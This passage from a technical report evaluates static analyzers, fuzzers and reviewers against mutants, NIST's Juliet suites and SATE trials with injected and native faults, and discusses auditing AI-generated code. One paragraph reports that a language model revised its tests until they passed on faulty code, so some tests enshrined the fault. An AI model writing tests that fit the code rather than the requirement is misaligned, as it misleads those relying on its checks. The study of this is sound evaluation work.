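For most pre-training operators, the median coupling strength was between 0.5 and 0.6, while the median similarity was between about 0.15 and 0.25. Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, counting ties in their favor. Even these more realistic mutants therefore failed on quite different inputs from the real faults they were supposed to represent.

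### Whether mutants look like real faults

Test results depend only on what a program does, but a reviewer also responds to how the code looks. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tried to recreate the exact code of 397 real bugs from five Java projects, which involved changes to 471 files. For each file, a search program applied successive mutations to the corrected version to try to reproduce the faulty one.

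The search fully rebuilt 14 of the 471 files (3%) with the eleven default operators of a popular mutation tool, and 27 (6%) with five more operators. Many of the failures were bugs that contained a method call absent from the corrected code or involved a whole conditional block, such as a check for a missing value. A tool that inserts method calls at random has almost no chance of putting a plausible call in a plausible place.

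Stein and colleagues nevertheless think that the competent programmer hypothesis holds. They estimate that 60% of the bugs would take ten mutations or fewer if the right operators existed. They extrapolated this figure from partly rebuilt files, and their conclusion depends on counting ten changes as a small departure. An earlier analysis of more than 4,000 projects found that most real bugs differ from correct code by more than a typical mutation does, though Stein and colleagues criticize its standard as too strict. In both analyses, standard mutants do not look like most real bugs.

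Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems reached a similar view. They inject software faults into one component to see whether the rest of the system keeps working, so they need the faults to be realistic. In 2006, João Durães and Henrique Madeira published a classification of 668 faults that developers had corrected in open-source programs. About two thirds were omissions, such as a missing function call or a missing condition. The researchers wrote operators to reproduce the most common kinds of fault, which accounted for about half of the 668. The search by Stein and colleagues fits this pattern. With the larger set of operators, about 80% of its steps deleted a method call and almost none swapped an arithmetic operator.

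Seeded faults of realistic kinds can still be too easy to detect. In 2013, Roberto Natella and colleagues, including Durães and Madeira, injected such faults into three real systems and ran the systems' ordinary regression tests, which consistently detected up to 72% of the faults. Developers would have found and removed those faults before release, so they don't represent the ones that remain in finished software.

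This result matters to auditors of AI-made designs. If an AI agent simulates its design and repairs every failure before delivering it, the delivered design contains only faults that the simulation missed. Seeded faults that the simulation would have caught therefore make the auditor's reviewer look better than it is. The auditor can avoid this by running the agent's own checks on each seeded design and discarding the seeds they detect. Charoosaei and colleagues do this with the projects' test suites, keeping only mutants that pass them all.

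Their results also show the danger of judging code without an independent statement of what it should do. They gave a language model code changes from three Python projects, each with a surviving mutant planted in it, and asked for tests. Between 8% and 17% of the tests checked for the faulty behavior, so they would have failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. The set-up favors the first outcome because the model revised its tests until they passed on the code it was given, but common test-writing tools work the same way.

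### Scoring fuzzers with mutants

Fuzzers easily outgrow the usual tests used to evaluate them. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) point out in *Mutation Analysis* that collections of past bugs favor tools that find the kinds of bugs people already know how to find. These collections can also be unfair to a popular fuzzer, since developers use it before release and the bugs it finds never enter the collection. Mutants avoid both problems because a tool can plant them everywhere in a program.

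Computing time was an obstacle to testing fuzzers with mutants, since each mutant normally needs its own fuzzing run. Görz and colleagues reduced it by putting many mutations that are unlikely to affect one another into a single program. They tested four fuzzers on seven programs with 141,278 mutations, which took about 16 years of processor time. The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the altered code for 30.9% of the mutations and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. Adding a tool that watches for memory errors raised the overall detection rate to 9.1%.

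Many mutants make a program give a wrong answer without crashing, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss them, so the 8.8% score does not estimate recall on security flaws. Görz and colleagues recommend the score for comparing fuzzers, and it does distinguish failure to reach a fault from failure to detect it. As evidence that mutants are relevant, they report that 71 of 100 recent publicly listed vulnerabilities were coupled to a mutation. But this coupling does not rule out the ranking problem that Luo and colleagues found.

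Gopinath and colleagues also claim that mutants are free of human bias. This is true of where the faults go, since the tool changes every possible place, but not of the kinds of fault, since people chose the operators. The standard operators leave out many of the omissions and misplaced calls that are common in real code.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

Gopinath and colleagues list static analyzers among the tools that testers can score with mutants, and testers could score AI reviewers the same way. But the coupling effect is a claim about tests. A test that checks a result closely enough to detect a changed operator will often detect other errors that alter the same result. A reviewer that notices a reversed comparison has not checked the result, and may overlook a missing condition two lines below.

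The faults that are hard to find by running code also differ from those that are hard to find by reading it. A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty line, the line corrupts the program's data, and the corruption reaches a point that is checked. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) measured how often errors disappear before reaching such a point. The rate was 0% for real faults and 3.7% for mutants in tests of single methods, and 11.4% for real faults in whole-program runs. A reviewer can see a faulty line whether or not its effects reach the output, so detection rates from test suites are a poor guide to how hard the same faults are to find by reading.

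Mutants may be especially easy for AI reviewers to detect. Allamanis and colleagues note that buggy code tends to be less predictable to a statistical model of code, and they used such a model to pick the mutants that looked most out of place. A language model may likewise notice a swapped operator because it looks odd, without working out what the code does, whereas an omitted requirement leaves no odd line to notice. This would help explain why Mahmud's reviewers did better on small planted faults than on genuine generator errors, though no study here tests this explanation directly.

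A reviewer that raises more alarms will catch more mutants and more native defects, so a correlation between the two across reviewers could reflect only how much each one reports. A fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate constant, as Papadakis and colleagues controlled for suite size by holding the number of tests constant.

The competent programmer hypothesis is about people, and all the studies above that tested it used faults that people made. An AI generator might produce code that is one operator away from correct, or neat code that does the wrong thing. Until someone measures which kinds of faults a particular generator makes, a high score on mutants is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch that generator's defects. A low score is more informative, because it means the reviewer misses even obvious faults such as a reversed comparison.

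## Trials on artificial programs: the Juliet suites

Engineers at the NSA's Center for Assured Software built the Juliet test suites by writing small programs to contain particular kinds of defect, whereas a mutation tool introduces defects into a working program. NIST has used the Juliet programs in three of its trials of static analyzers.

Those trials belong to NIST's Software Assurance Metrics And Tool Evaluation project (SAMATE). In each Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), NIST chooses programs, toolmakers usually run their own tools on them, and NIST analyzes the reports. The project also maintains the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a public library of programs with recorded weaknesses that includes Juliet. NIST lists the security company Fortify, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a Toyota research center among SARD's contributors.

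The first version has 59,125 test cases covering 177 CWE entries, with 9.6 million lines of code, according to *Sticking to the Facts* (2011), a set of NSA slides on the agency's tool studies. About three quarters of the cases are in C or C++ and the rest are in Java. The choice of weaknesses slightly favors the tools. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi explain in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* that the designers chose weaknesses that were common, easy to exploit, or already caught by existing tools.

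### One test case taken apart

Each case contains one flawed function and one or more corrected functions that do the same job as far as possible. One of the C cases is about format strings. The first argument of C's `printf` function is a format, a piece of text that may contain instructions such as `%s`, which means "insert a string here". The flawed function reads up to 99 characters from the user and passes them to `printf` as the format. A user who types formatting instructions can then make the program print parts of its memory or even write to it. The corrected function supplies a fixed format and treats the user's text as data. The important difference is in one line:

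```c
printf(buf);         /* in the flawed function */
printf("%s", buf);   /* in the corrected function */
```

The flawed function is named `CWE134_Uncontrolled_Format_String__scanf_to_printf_01_bad`. The name gives the number and title of the weakness, the particular way of coding it (text goes from `scanf` to `printf`), the number of the surrounding pattern, and the word "bad". The names of corrected functions contain "good", so a script can score a tool without anyone reading the code. In the NSA's scheme, a warning of the right type for the case counts as a hit in a "bad" function and as a false alarm in a "good" one. A case without a hit counts as a miss.

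The suite repeats many flaws in up to 18 control-flow patterns and 22 data-flow patterns. Pattern 01 is the simplest form of the flaw. A control-flow pattern might put the flaw behind a condition that is always true, so that the tool has to work out whether the program can reach it. A data-flow pattern passes the dangerous value through, for example, another function or source file before the program uses it.

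Many data-flow cases have two kinds of corrected function. One gets its value from a safe source but keeps the risky use. The other keeps the dangerous source but makes the use safe. A tool that flags every risky use will raise a false alarm on the first, and a tool that flags every dangerous source will raise one on the second. To classify both correctly, a tool has to check whether a value from a dangerous source reaches a risky use.

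Because of this repetition, the suite contains far fewer distinct flaws than test cases. Its 59,125 cases come from 1,959 flaw types, or about 30 per type. A tool that recognizes a flaw in one setting will often recognize it in most of the others.

Later versions are larger and have fewer mistakes. NIST used almost 90,000 cases, most of the suite at the time, for SATE V. It then corrected about two dozen systematic problems in version 1.2 and added cases in which adding or subtracting 1 takes a number past its limit. The resulting version, 1.3, has over 64,000 cases in C and C++ alone.

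### What the NSA and NIST found

In its 2009 study, the NSA ran five tools on 207 C and C++ cases, one for each flaw type. These cases had no control-flow or data-flow patterns. In 2010 it ran nine tools, six commercial and three open source, on the full suite, with seven tools for each language. The agency ran every tool itself with the tool's default settings, whereas the toolmakers in NIST's expositions could choose their own settings.

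The NSA sorted the weaknesses into 13 classes, such as buffer handling, injection and error handling. The average tool covered 8 classes and reported 22% of the flaws in those 8. Its recall over the whole suite was lower, because the 22% excludes the classes in which it found nothing.

The ranking of the tools depended on the class of weakness. By F-score, which combines precision and recall, an open-source tool was the strongest Java tool for control flow, code quality and error handling. The open-source tools were the weakest for authentication and pointer handling. The NSA concluded that tools are not interchangeable and that a buyer can get better results by combining tools with different strengths. Delaitre and colleagues (2015) also note that the order of the tools on precision and recall changed from one weakness to another.

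A single score for the whole suite hides differences in a tool's performance between classes, because the classes vary greatly in size. Buffer handling has 11,386 of the C and C++ cases, while information leaks have 283. Buffer handling and "initialization and shutdown" together make up 47% of the C and C++ cases, so a tool that does well on those two will have high overall recall even if it does poorly on the other eleven. The sizes depend mainly on how many ways the NSA's engineers found to code each flaw and how many patterns they could put it in, not on how often programmers make the mistake.

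*Report on the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) IV* (Okun, Delaitre and Black, 2013) describes SATE IV, where NIST first used Juliet. Five tools ran on version 1.0, and each scored no hits in several categories of weakness. At the same workshop, the NSA presented a newer study with nine tools for C and C++. Together, the tools in that study missed 21% of the C and C++ flaws and 27% of the Java flaws, even though the test programs were small.

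### An independent trial of three commercial tools

The NSA did not publish results for individual tools. In 2015, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, then at West Virginia University, published results for each of three widely used commercial tools, which they did not name. They chose tools that work in different ways and used only the Juliet cases for weaknesses that all three claimed to detect. This left 21,265 C and C++ cases covering 22 kinds of weakness, and 7,516 Java cases covering 19.

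| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: recall over all cases | 25% | 32% | 59% |
| C/C++: average of the recalls for each kind | 21% | 26% | 39% |
| C/C++: false-alarm rate over all cases | 35% | 12% | 7% |
| Java: recall over all cases | 14% | 26% | 3% |
| Java: average of the recalls for each kind | 49% | 35% | 36% |
| Java: false-alarm rate over all cases | 10% | 19% | 1% |

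The three tools' precision ranged from 28% to 82% on C and C++ and from 34% to 56% on Java. Tool C performed best on C and C++, with the highest recall and the fewest false alarms, but it found only 3% of the flaws on Java.

Which tool is best for Java depends on how recall is averaged. Tool B has the highest recall over all cases, but tool A has the highest average recall across kinds of defect. Three of the 19 kinds (integer overflow, unchecked array indexes and the web flaw response splitting) make up 88% of the Java cases, so recall over all cases mostly measures performance on those three. The average across kinds gives every kind the same weight, including four with only one case each. Neither weighting is based on how often these defects occur in real programs.

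All three tools missed every case of six kinds of flaw in C and C++. These included using the wrong operator and writing a comparison where the programmer meant an assignment, which are much like the changes that mutation tools make. The six kinds make up only 4.5% of the cases, so they hardly affect overall recall. Three of them have 19 cases each, which matches one flaw in its simplest form and in 18 control-flow patterns. Missing all 19 is therefore probably a single failure to recognize the flaw.

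A tool does better than random guessing if its recall is higher than its false-alarm rate. Tossing a coin for each function would give 50% for both, while tool C's recall for C and C++ is 59% and its false-alarm rate is 7%. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi are therefore too harsh when they conclude, because most of the recall figures are below 50%, that the tools' ability to detect vulnerabilities was close to random guessing or worse.

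The scoring rule partly explains why tool A's figures for C and C++, 25% and 35%, look worse than guessing. In a flawed function, the researchers counted a warning as a hit only if it named the right weakness or a close relative in the CWE hierarchy, but in a corrected function they counted any security warning as a false alarm. Tool A would have scored better under the NSA's rule, which ignores warnings of the wrong type in both kinds of function.

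The researchers also tested whether any tool ranked consistently above the others across the kinds of weakness, and found no significant difference in recall. They excluded kinds with fewer than ten cases, which left only 19 kinds for C and C++ and 12 for Java. This result is weak evidence that the tools are equally good, because there were so few kinds and the tools did well on different ones.

### Tools designed never to miss a defect

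Most commercial analyzers use shortcuts that let them handle millions of lines of code but make them miss some defects. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, define a *finding* as a definite statement that a site does or does not have a certain weakness. A *sound* analyzer never makes an incorrect finding. A sound tool would be ideal for the auditor with an empty defect list, because it would have made a finding of "no defect" at every site where it raised no warning.

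A sound tool can still raise false alarms. For example, a program might read a number and divide by it only after checking that it is not zero. The division is safe, but a tool may record the number's possible values as a single range from the smallest integer to the largest. It can't exclude zero from the middle of that range, so it warns of a possible division by zero. The warning means only that the tool could not rule the error out, so it is not an incorrect finding.

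NIST added a separate track for sound tools in SATE V and named its rules the Ockham criteria, after William of Ockham. For SATE VI, there were three:

1. The toolmaker claims that the tool is sound.
2. For at least one class of weakness and one test case, the tool produces findings for at least 75% of the relevant sites.
3. The tool makes no incorrect findings. A single one disqualifies it.

The second criterion excludes tools that warn about every site and so never declare one safe.

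In SATE V, NIST checked the third criterion by listing every site in the relevant classes, removing those with warnings, and confirming that none of the rest contained a known defect. In SATE VI, it skipped the list of sites and checked only that every known defect had a warning. The two checks are equivalent for the third criterion, but NIST could no longer calculate the second criterion, which requires the number of sites. Delaitre and colleagues believe both tools in SATE VI met the second criterion because each produced thousands of warnings. This is a poor argument because, when a tool reports a site as safe by giving no warning, more warnings mean fewer findings.

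The only tool in the SATE V track was Frama-C, an open-source set of tools for analyzing C programs. NIST reviewed eight classes of warnings on Juliet 1.2 and concluded that Frama-C satisfied the criteria. In SATE VI, NIST reported that two tools satisfied the criteria on Juliet 1.3. One was a newer Frama-C with a plug-in named Eva, which calculates the values each variable can take. The other was Astrée, a commercial analyzer for safety-critical software from the German company AbsInt. Astrée warned about all 18,954 known defects that NIST considered for it, and Frama-C warned about all 18,826 considered for Frama-C.

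These perfect scores apply to a selected part of the suite. NIST left out the C++ cases for Astrée, which did not support C++ at the time, and some of the cases that need Windows software. For Frama-C, it left out the cases built around `gets`, an unsafe library function that Frama-C's library did not model correctly. NIST also excused Frama-C for missing the second of two listed flaws in 114 cases. Frama-C had warned about the first flaw and then stopped its analysis, as it does when a program reaches a state in which the C standard allows anything to happen. An engineer who uses such a tool has to repair the first defect and run the analysis again before relying on the absence of warnings about the rest of that path.

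Black and Walia acknowledge that they planned to interpret the rules liberally and sometimes assumed that a tool was working properly where the evidence called for human judgment. They published their scripts and data, so others can check these decisions.

The repetition in Juliet also limits what can be concluded from a perfect score. If about 30 of the sites share each flaw type, as in version 1.0, then 18,954 successes count as roughly 630 independent ones. By the rule of three, the tool could still miss about 0.5% of flaw types like these. Much of the case for trusting a sound tool therefore depends on the mathematical argument for its method, and the test is used to catch mistakes in the implementation.

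The results do not include a false-alarm rate. Maroneze (2018), in *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3*, gives the Frama-C team's own count from about 45,400 programs, half of them flawed and half corrected. Frama-C missed none of the flawed programs and raised a false alarm on 751 of the corrected ones. This is a false-alarm rate of about 3%, a precision of about 97% and a discrimination rate of about 97%. (Maroneze's own "precision" of 98.3% is the share of all programs that the tool judged correctly.)

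The three commercial tools in the 2015 study look much weaker than this, but the comparison is uneven because Frama-C's developers picked 29 kinds of weakness that their tool handles. Most of these cause a run-time error, such as writing outside a block of memory. The developers left out kinds such as the misuse of encryption, where the program runs normally but does the wrong thing. An empty list from Frama-C is therefore strong evidence that a program is free of the run-time errors it checks for, but it doesn't show whether the program calculates the right answer.

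### Errors in Juliet's own answer list

Version 1.2 of Juliet came without an independent list of where its defects were, so NIST had to build one from comments the NSA's engineers left in the code. The comments were inconsistent. A comment might be two or three lines above the flaw, and sometimes the flawed and the corrected code had the same comment. Black and Walia wrote a program to turn the comments into a list, then repeatedly compared the list with the tools' warnings.

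The first comparison almost always gave thousands of mismatches. Many occurred only because the tool and the answer list gave different lines for the same defect. Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) mentions this as a problem for several tools, along with outdated answer lists. Many other mismatches came from mistakes in the list, and Astrée's alarms led NIST to find and fix thousands of these mistakes. The list had no entries for the arithmetic overflows in one group of cases and gave wrong locations for many cases in another. It also had 72 entries for errors that NIST had already removed from the code.

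The test programs also contained mistakes, which the generator had copied many times. In SATE V, Frama-C's reports exposed three unintended flaws that affected 416 cases. In SATE VI, its warnings exposed 38 cases with incorrect "good" code, all variants of one way to square an integer. Maroneze describes a faulty correction in which a "good" function checks that a number is small enough to square safely, but the check itself can overflow on some machines if the number is very large. The scoring script would count a correct warning about this line as a false alarm.

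Such mistakes lower the scores of good tools more than those of bad ones. Suppose 2% of the entries in a list are wrong. A perfect tool would score 98%, and all its apparent misses would be errors in the list. A tool that finds half of the real defects would score 49%, and nobody would investigate the missing point. Researchers had run more than a dozen ordinary tools on Juliet before the Ockham track, but each mismatch became worth investigating only when the tools were supposed to miss nothing. The six faulty pairs in Mahmud's suite had a similar effect.

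Maroneze considers the problems in the code few for a suite of this size and takes this as a sign of high quality. This is compatible with NIST's account, because most of the errors were in the list rather than the programs.

### Whether a good Juliet score means a good tool

Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering, objects that a toolmaker could easily pass the Ockham test by writing patterns that match the suite's known problems. NIST's rules prohibit filtering the output specially for the test, but NIST can't easily see why a tool recognizes a flaw. Juliet is especially open to this because it is public and its cases are regular. A toolmaker who had studied one case of a flaw type would know what to expect in some 30 others.

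Frama-C's developers chose their settings for SATE VI with Juliet in mind. One setting makes the tool track whether a value can be positive, negative or zero, which the range-based tool in the division example did not do. It removed 308 false alarms, and another setting removed false alarms in 184 tests. Both are general techniques that would help on other programs, but the Juliet score would have risen by the same amount if the developers had taught the tool to recognize those particular cases, so it is hard to tell from the score whether a tool has improved or has only been tuned to the suite.

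The mix of flawed and sound code is also unrealistic. In the C and C++ cases of the 2015 study, 35% of the scored functions were flawed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, tool C's precision would fall from 82% to about 8% in a program where 1% of the functions were flawed. The NSA acknowledged this limitation and noted that tools may do better on its simple cases than on natural code.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi compared results on Juliet with results on real programs by running their tools on older versions of three open-source programs with 44 known vulnerabilities. Tool A found 8 of them, tool C found 6 and tool B found 3. In the two programs written in C, tool C found 1 of 12, compared with 59% of the C and C++ cases in Juliet. It gave the same warning after the developers had fixed the problem, so it had not distinguished the defect from its correction. The gap does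 not measure the effect of realism alone, because the vulnerabilities were of different kinds. Five of the 12 concerned permissions and access control, which the Juliet part of the study did not cover. At NIST's 2019 workshop, Paul Anderson said that small examples of real programs are far better than tiny artificial tests.

The argument for Juliet is that it can test a single ability of a tool in isolation. Suppose a tool catches a flaw in pattern 01 and in every control-flow pattern, but misses it whenever the dangerous value passes through a second file. The tester then knows that the tool does not follow data between files. When a tool misses a vulnerability in a web server with millions of lines of code, the tester cannot identify the cause from the miss alone, because the tool might have failed for many reasons.

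The other advantage is mechanical scoring, which makes a trial with tens of thousands of cases practical and lets toolmakers repeat it after every change to check that they have not broken anything. It also avoids errors in human judgment. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi cite an industrial study in which developers who examined a tool's warnings were no better than chance at recognizing the false ones. Scores that depend on such judgments may be less reliable than scores based on an imperfect list of known defects.

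Juliet is more useful for showing what a tool can't do than for estimating how much it will catch. A tool that misses the simplest form of a flaw in a program of a page or two is unlikely to find it in a large program, but catching all 30 variants shows only that the tool can handle the flaw in isolation.

A tester has to change Juliet before using it on an AI reviewer. Juliet's function names contain "good" or "bad", and its comments mark the flaw and the fix. A static analyzer normally ignores names and comments, but a language model reads both. The tester would have to rename the functions, delete the comments and show the flawed and corrected versions separately, because a model that sees them together can find the flaw by comparing them. Renaming would not help if the model had learned the suite in training. The control-flow and data-flow patterns would still be useful, since a reviewer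 that finds a flaw within one function but misses it across two files is likely to have the same trouble with a design that an AI agent has split into many modules.

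## Trials on real programs with injected and recorded defects

Testers can get more realistic code than Juliet's by injecting faults into working software, but the faults may still be unrealistic. Delaitre and colleagues describe several automatic injectors, whose faults differ from ordinary programming mistakes in various ways.

### How injectors work

STONESOUP was a program of the U.S. Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Its engineers made 7,770 test cases by inserting small pieces of faulty code into 16 open-source programs. The cases include some inputs that trigger the fault and some that don't. The inserted code is unrelated to the data or logic of the program around it, so an assessor can find the fault without understanding the program. An AI reviewer might notice the inserted code simply because it looks out of place.

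EvilCoder, which Jannik Pewny and Thorsten Holz published in 2016, creates faults by weakening or removing a program's checks instead of adding faulty code. It starts from a risky operation, such as copying a block of memory, and traces the data back to their source. If a user controls that source, such as a file, EvilCoder weakens or removes the checks along the way. The result resembles a programmer's oversight, and omissions are common among real faults. However, EvilCoder does not produce an input that triggers the fault. A second check elsewhere in the program may make the change harmless, in which case an assessor is right to report nothing. EvilCoder also chooses its targets by static analysis, which may favor static analyzers in a test because the faults lie on paths that such tools can follow.

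LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) runs the program on a sample input and tracks the input's bytes to find those that do not affect which path the program takes, such as the text of a comment stored in an image file. It then adds code that passes those bytes to a later operation, such as a memory access, and makes the operation fail when they have certain values. Because changing these bytes does not stop the program from reaching the fault, LAVA can edit the sample input to produce a triggering input for each fault. It can inject thousands of faults in minutes, and each occurs for very few inputs, which makes LAVA well suited to testing fuzzers. But a programmer would rarely connect an image's comment to an unrelated memory access by mistake.

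Bug-Injector comes from GrammaTech, which also makes a static analyzer. It takes a program, tests for it and fault templates. It runs the tests to find places where a template fits, then fills in the template with data the program already uses. Each faulty version comes with a test input that runs the injected fault. The faults fit into the program better than STONESOUP's snippets, but they still come from templates, like the flaws in Juliet.

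### How one fault can hide another

In a program with many injected faults, one fault can prevent another from occurring, a problem that Delaitre and colleagues call *bug shadowing*. Suppose a program copies a message into a 100-byte block of memory without checking the message's length. Any message longer than 100 bytes makes the program write outside the block. A second fault, further along the same path, occurs only when the message is longer than 1,000 bytes. Every message that could trigger the second fault triggers the first one before it, so the second never occurs.

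When one fault hides another, a fuzzer can't trigger the second until somebody repairs the first. A static analyzer may also stop at the first fault, as Frama-C did on some of the Juliet cases. Counting the hidden fault as a miss understates what the tool could find once the first fault is repaired.

For SATE VI, the NIST team put faults in functions that the program rarely calls, and avoided choosing functions that run on the same inputs. After each injection, they reran the triggering inputs for all the earlier faults. If an input triggered the wrong fault and they could not easily correct this, they usually removed the newest fault. These rules also make the faults more realistic, since developers would probably have noticed a fault that occurs on most inputs.

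### Native and injected faults in the same program

SATE VI ran from 2018 to 2023. It included eleven tools for C and seven for Java, not counting the Ockham track for sound tools. Under the rules in NIST's *SATE VI*, toolmakers had two months to run their tools and could not edit the reports by hand. For most programs, they analyzed a faulty version and a repaired version separately. NIST identified the tools by letter instead of name in the published results.

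The main C program was an old version of Wireshark, the network analyzer. The team took 49 vulnerabilities from Wireshark's bug tracker and injected 26 faults. A search program listed places where a fault could go, such as loops that free memory, and people then wrote the faults. Eight used a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) without first giving it a value, nine moved a pointer far out of range, and nine imitated bugs from Wireshark's history.

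NIST also used Bug-Injector to put 30 faults into SQLite, a database program. A third set of programs came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic defense systems that DARPA, the U.S. military research agency, ran in 2016. Security experts had written those programs with faults in them from the start, and NIST scored a sample of 111. The table gives the recall of the eight tools that found anything in Wireshark. The other three found none of the listed faults in any of the C programs.

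| Tool | Wireshark, 49 native | Wireshark, 26 injected | SQLite, 30 injected | Cyber Grand Challenge, 111 written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% | 60% | 5% |
| B | 16% | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| K | 10% | 12% | 87% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| E | 6% | 35% | 13% | 13% |
| H | 6% | 35% | 23% | 13% |
| F | 2% | 42% | 0% | 6% |
| G | 0% | 31% | 13% | 3% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 31% | 7% |

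(One of NIST's own tables gives some of the Wireshark figures for injected faults under the wrong letters. The figures here match each tool's total.)

On average, the tools found 29% of the injected faults in Wireshark and 9% of the native ones, and every tool had higher recall on the injected faults. Tool F found 42% of the injected faults but only 1 of the 49 native ones. Tool B's recall differed much less, at 19% for injected faults and 16% for native ones. Injecting faults into a real program therefore does not guarantee a representative test, and no single correction for the difference in recall would work for every tool.

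The tools also distinguished injected faults from their repairs more reliably than they did native faults. The average discrimination rate was 27% on injected faults, almost as high as recall. It was 6% on native faults, because the tools gave the same warning about the repaired code for about a quarter of the native faults they found.

### Whether injected faults rank the tools correctly

Tool F came first on the injected faults in Wireshark and second to last on the native ones. Tool B came second on the native faults and second to last on the injected ones. Across the eight tools, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

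This does not establish that injected faults reverse the ranking. With eight tools, two unrelated rankings would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The counts behind the ranks are also small. Tool C found 9 of the native faults and Tool B found 8. If the true difference is this small, it would take thousands of faults to show reliably which is better. Tool C's 18% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 32%.

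The tools also ranked differently on the two sets of injected faults. Tool F did best on Wireshark's but found none of SQLite's, while Tool K did worst on Wireshark's and best on SQLite's. A tool's score depended as much on how NIST had made the faults as on their being artificial.

Delaitre and colleagues warn against using the results to rate or choose tools, because the choice and size of the test programs can greatly affect performance and engineers normally adapt a tool to their own code over time. They advise potential users to test tools on the code they want to check. No tool was best on all three C test sets, which supports this advice.

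### Why the injected faults were easier

NIST rated each fault in Wireshark by how hard it should be for static analysis. A low-complexity fault usually lies within one function, and a fault that involves several functions is rated medium or higher. The extreme level is for faults that a static analyzer can't decide. The last column of the table shows the average recall of the eight tools.

| Complexity | Native faults | Injected faults | Average recall |
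|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 29 | 4 | 9% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 6% |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | 1% |

Most of the native faults are of medium or high complexity, while most of the injected faults are either simple or practically impossible to find. Nine of the ten practically impossible ones come from a single recipe, which adds ten times the length of a data packet to a pointer. The program then reads from the wrong address, but a static analyzer can hardly tell that address from a valid one. Delaitre and colleagues recommend never using this recipe again, and assume that no tool found any of the nine faults. If so, average recall on the other 17 injected faults was about 45%. The 29% average for all injected faults therefore combines very easy faults with almost impossible ones, and does not describe either group.

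Delaitre and colleagues suggest that the tools find a larger share of injected faults than of native ones partly because the injected faults are less complex. The figures in the table imply that if recall depended only on complexity, the tools would find about 13% of the native faults and 21% of the injected ones. They actually find 9% and 29%, so complexity accounts for about two fifths of the gap. An auditor who adjusted for complexity in this way would still overestimate recall on native faults.

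Part of the gap remains even among simple faults of one kind. Wireshark had eight injected and three native pointer errors of low complexity. Tools E, F and H found all eight injected errors, and Tool G found seven. Tool E found one of the three native errors, and the other tools found none. Three native errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but NIST's ratings may not capture everything that makes a fault hard to find.

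Much of the gap also depends on eight injected faults that Tools E, F, G and H all found. Tool G found no others. Without those eight, recall on injected faults would fall to 6% for Tools E and H, 17% for Tool F and zero for Tool G. Only Tool F would still do clearly better on injected faults than on native ones. The four tools' results therefore mostly show that NIST injected eight faults that several tools can find, and are not four independent confirmations that injected faults are easier.

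The gap also varies between classes of fault. The tools found similar shares of native and injected buffer errors, 9% and 11%. They found 6% of native initialization errors, where a program uses a variable before giving it a value, but 55% of injected ones. For calculation errors, they found 19% of the eight native faults and none of the four injected ones.

The faults in the Cyber Grand Challenge programs were artificial too, but the tools found only 7% of them. Most were of medium complexity, like the native faults in Wireshark. The programs also use their own functions for managing memory and text, which may have hindered the tools. Artificial faults are therefore not always easy to find, and similar average recall on artificial and native faults does not show that the two kinds are alike.

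### Faulty injections

The high scores on SQLite are partly due to mistakes in the injection. Bug-Injector is supposed to use data from the program itself, and in many of the 30 faults it chose the same variable, which SQLite sets once to a fixed value and an attacker can't change. Delaitre and colleagues first put the number of these faults at 10, then at 26. A tool could therefore find such a fault without working out whether a user's input can reach it.

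In ten cases, NIST expected a calculation to overflow and the program then to write outside a block of memory. Because the variable in the calculation always has the same value, the result was exactly zero. Depending on the system, the program would then get either an empty block or no block at all, and these lead to different kinds of error. NIST's record was therefore unclear about what the fault was and where it would take effect.

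The repairs were faulty as well. In 14 of them, a condition that could never be true kept the program from ever running the dangerous line. A tool that ignores code that never runs would pass this test even if it could not recognize the repair. Four other faults took effect in the same function, and when a tool warned only about that function, NIST could not tell which of the four the tool had found.

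Paul Anderson noted at NIST's workshop that the SQLite faults came from only five templates. The 30 faults are therefore far from independent. Tool K found 26 of them but gave the same warning about the repaired version in 23 cases, so its recall was 87% and its discrimination rate only 10%.

NIST injected 30 faults into Sakai, a learning system written in Java. Each fault let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The faulty code joined pieces of text into a query with an unsafe method, and the repaired code used a safe one, so a tool could tell faulty code from repaired code by looking for the unsafe method's name. Delaitre and colleagues conclude that the repaired code should also have used the unsafe method, but with properly filtered input, so that a tool would have to check the filtering.

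### A smaller gap in Java

The gap was smaller in DSpace, a Java program for running online archives. NIST collected 18 native faults and injected 12. All were cross-site scripting faults, in which a web program puts a user's text into a page without removing any code in that text. A summary table in the report lists 9 and 4 faults, but the text and the results use 18 and 12.

The five tools that found anything had an average recall of 54% on the native faults and 68% on the injected ones. For four of the tools, recall differed by less than 10 percentage points between the two groups, but Tool N found 22% of the native faults and 75% of the injected ones. The tools ranked in almost the same order by recall on both groups, with a correlation of 0.9.

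Recall can be misleading here too, since Tool P reported all 30 faults but also gave warnings about 26 of the repaired versions. Tool N ranked fourth of the five tools by discrimination rate on native faults and second on injected ones. All the injected faults had low complexity, while 12 of the 18 native ones had medium complexity. This imbalance, also present in Wireshark, may have contributed to the gap.

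Injected faults may therefore represent native ones better when all the faults are of one well-defined kind. But the DSpace trial covered one program, five tools and 30 faults, and DSpace differs from Wireshark in language, size and kind of fault, so the trial can't show which of these differences matters.

### Tests on recorded vulnerabilities

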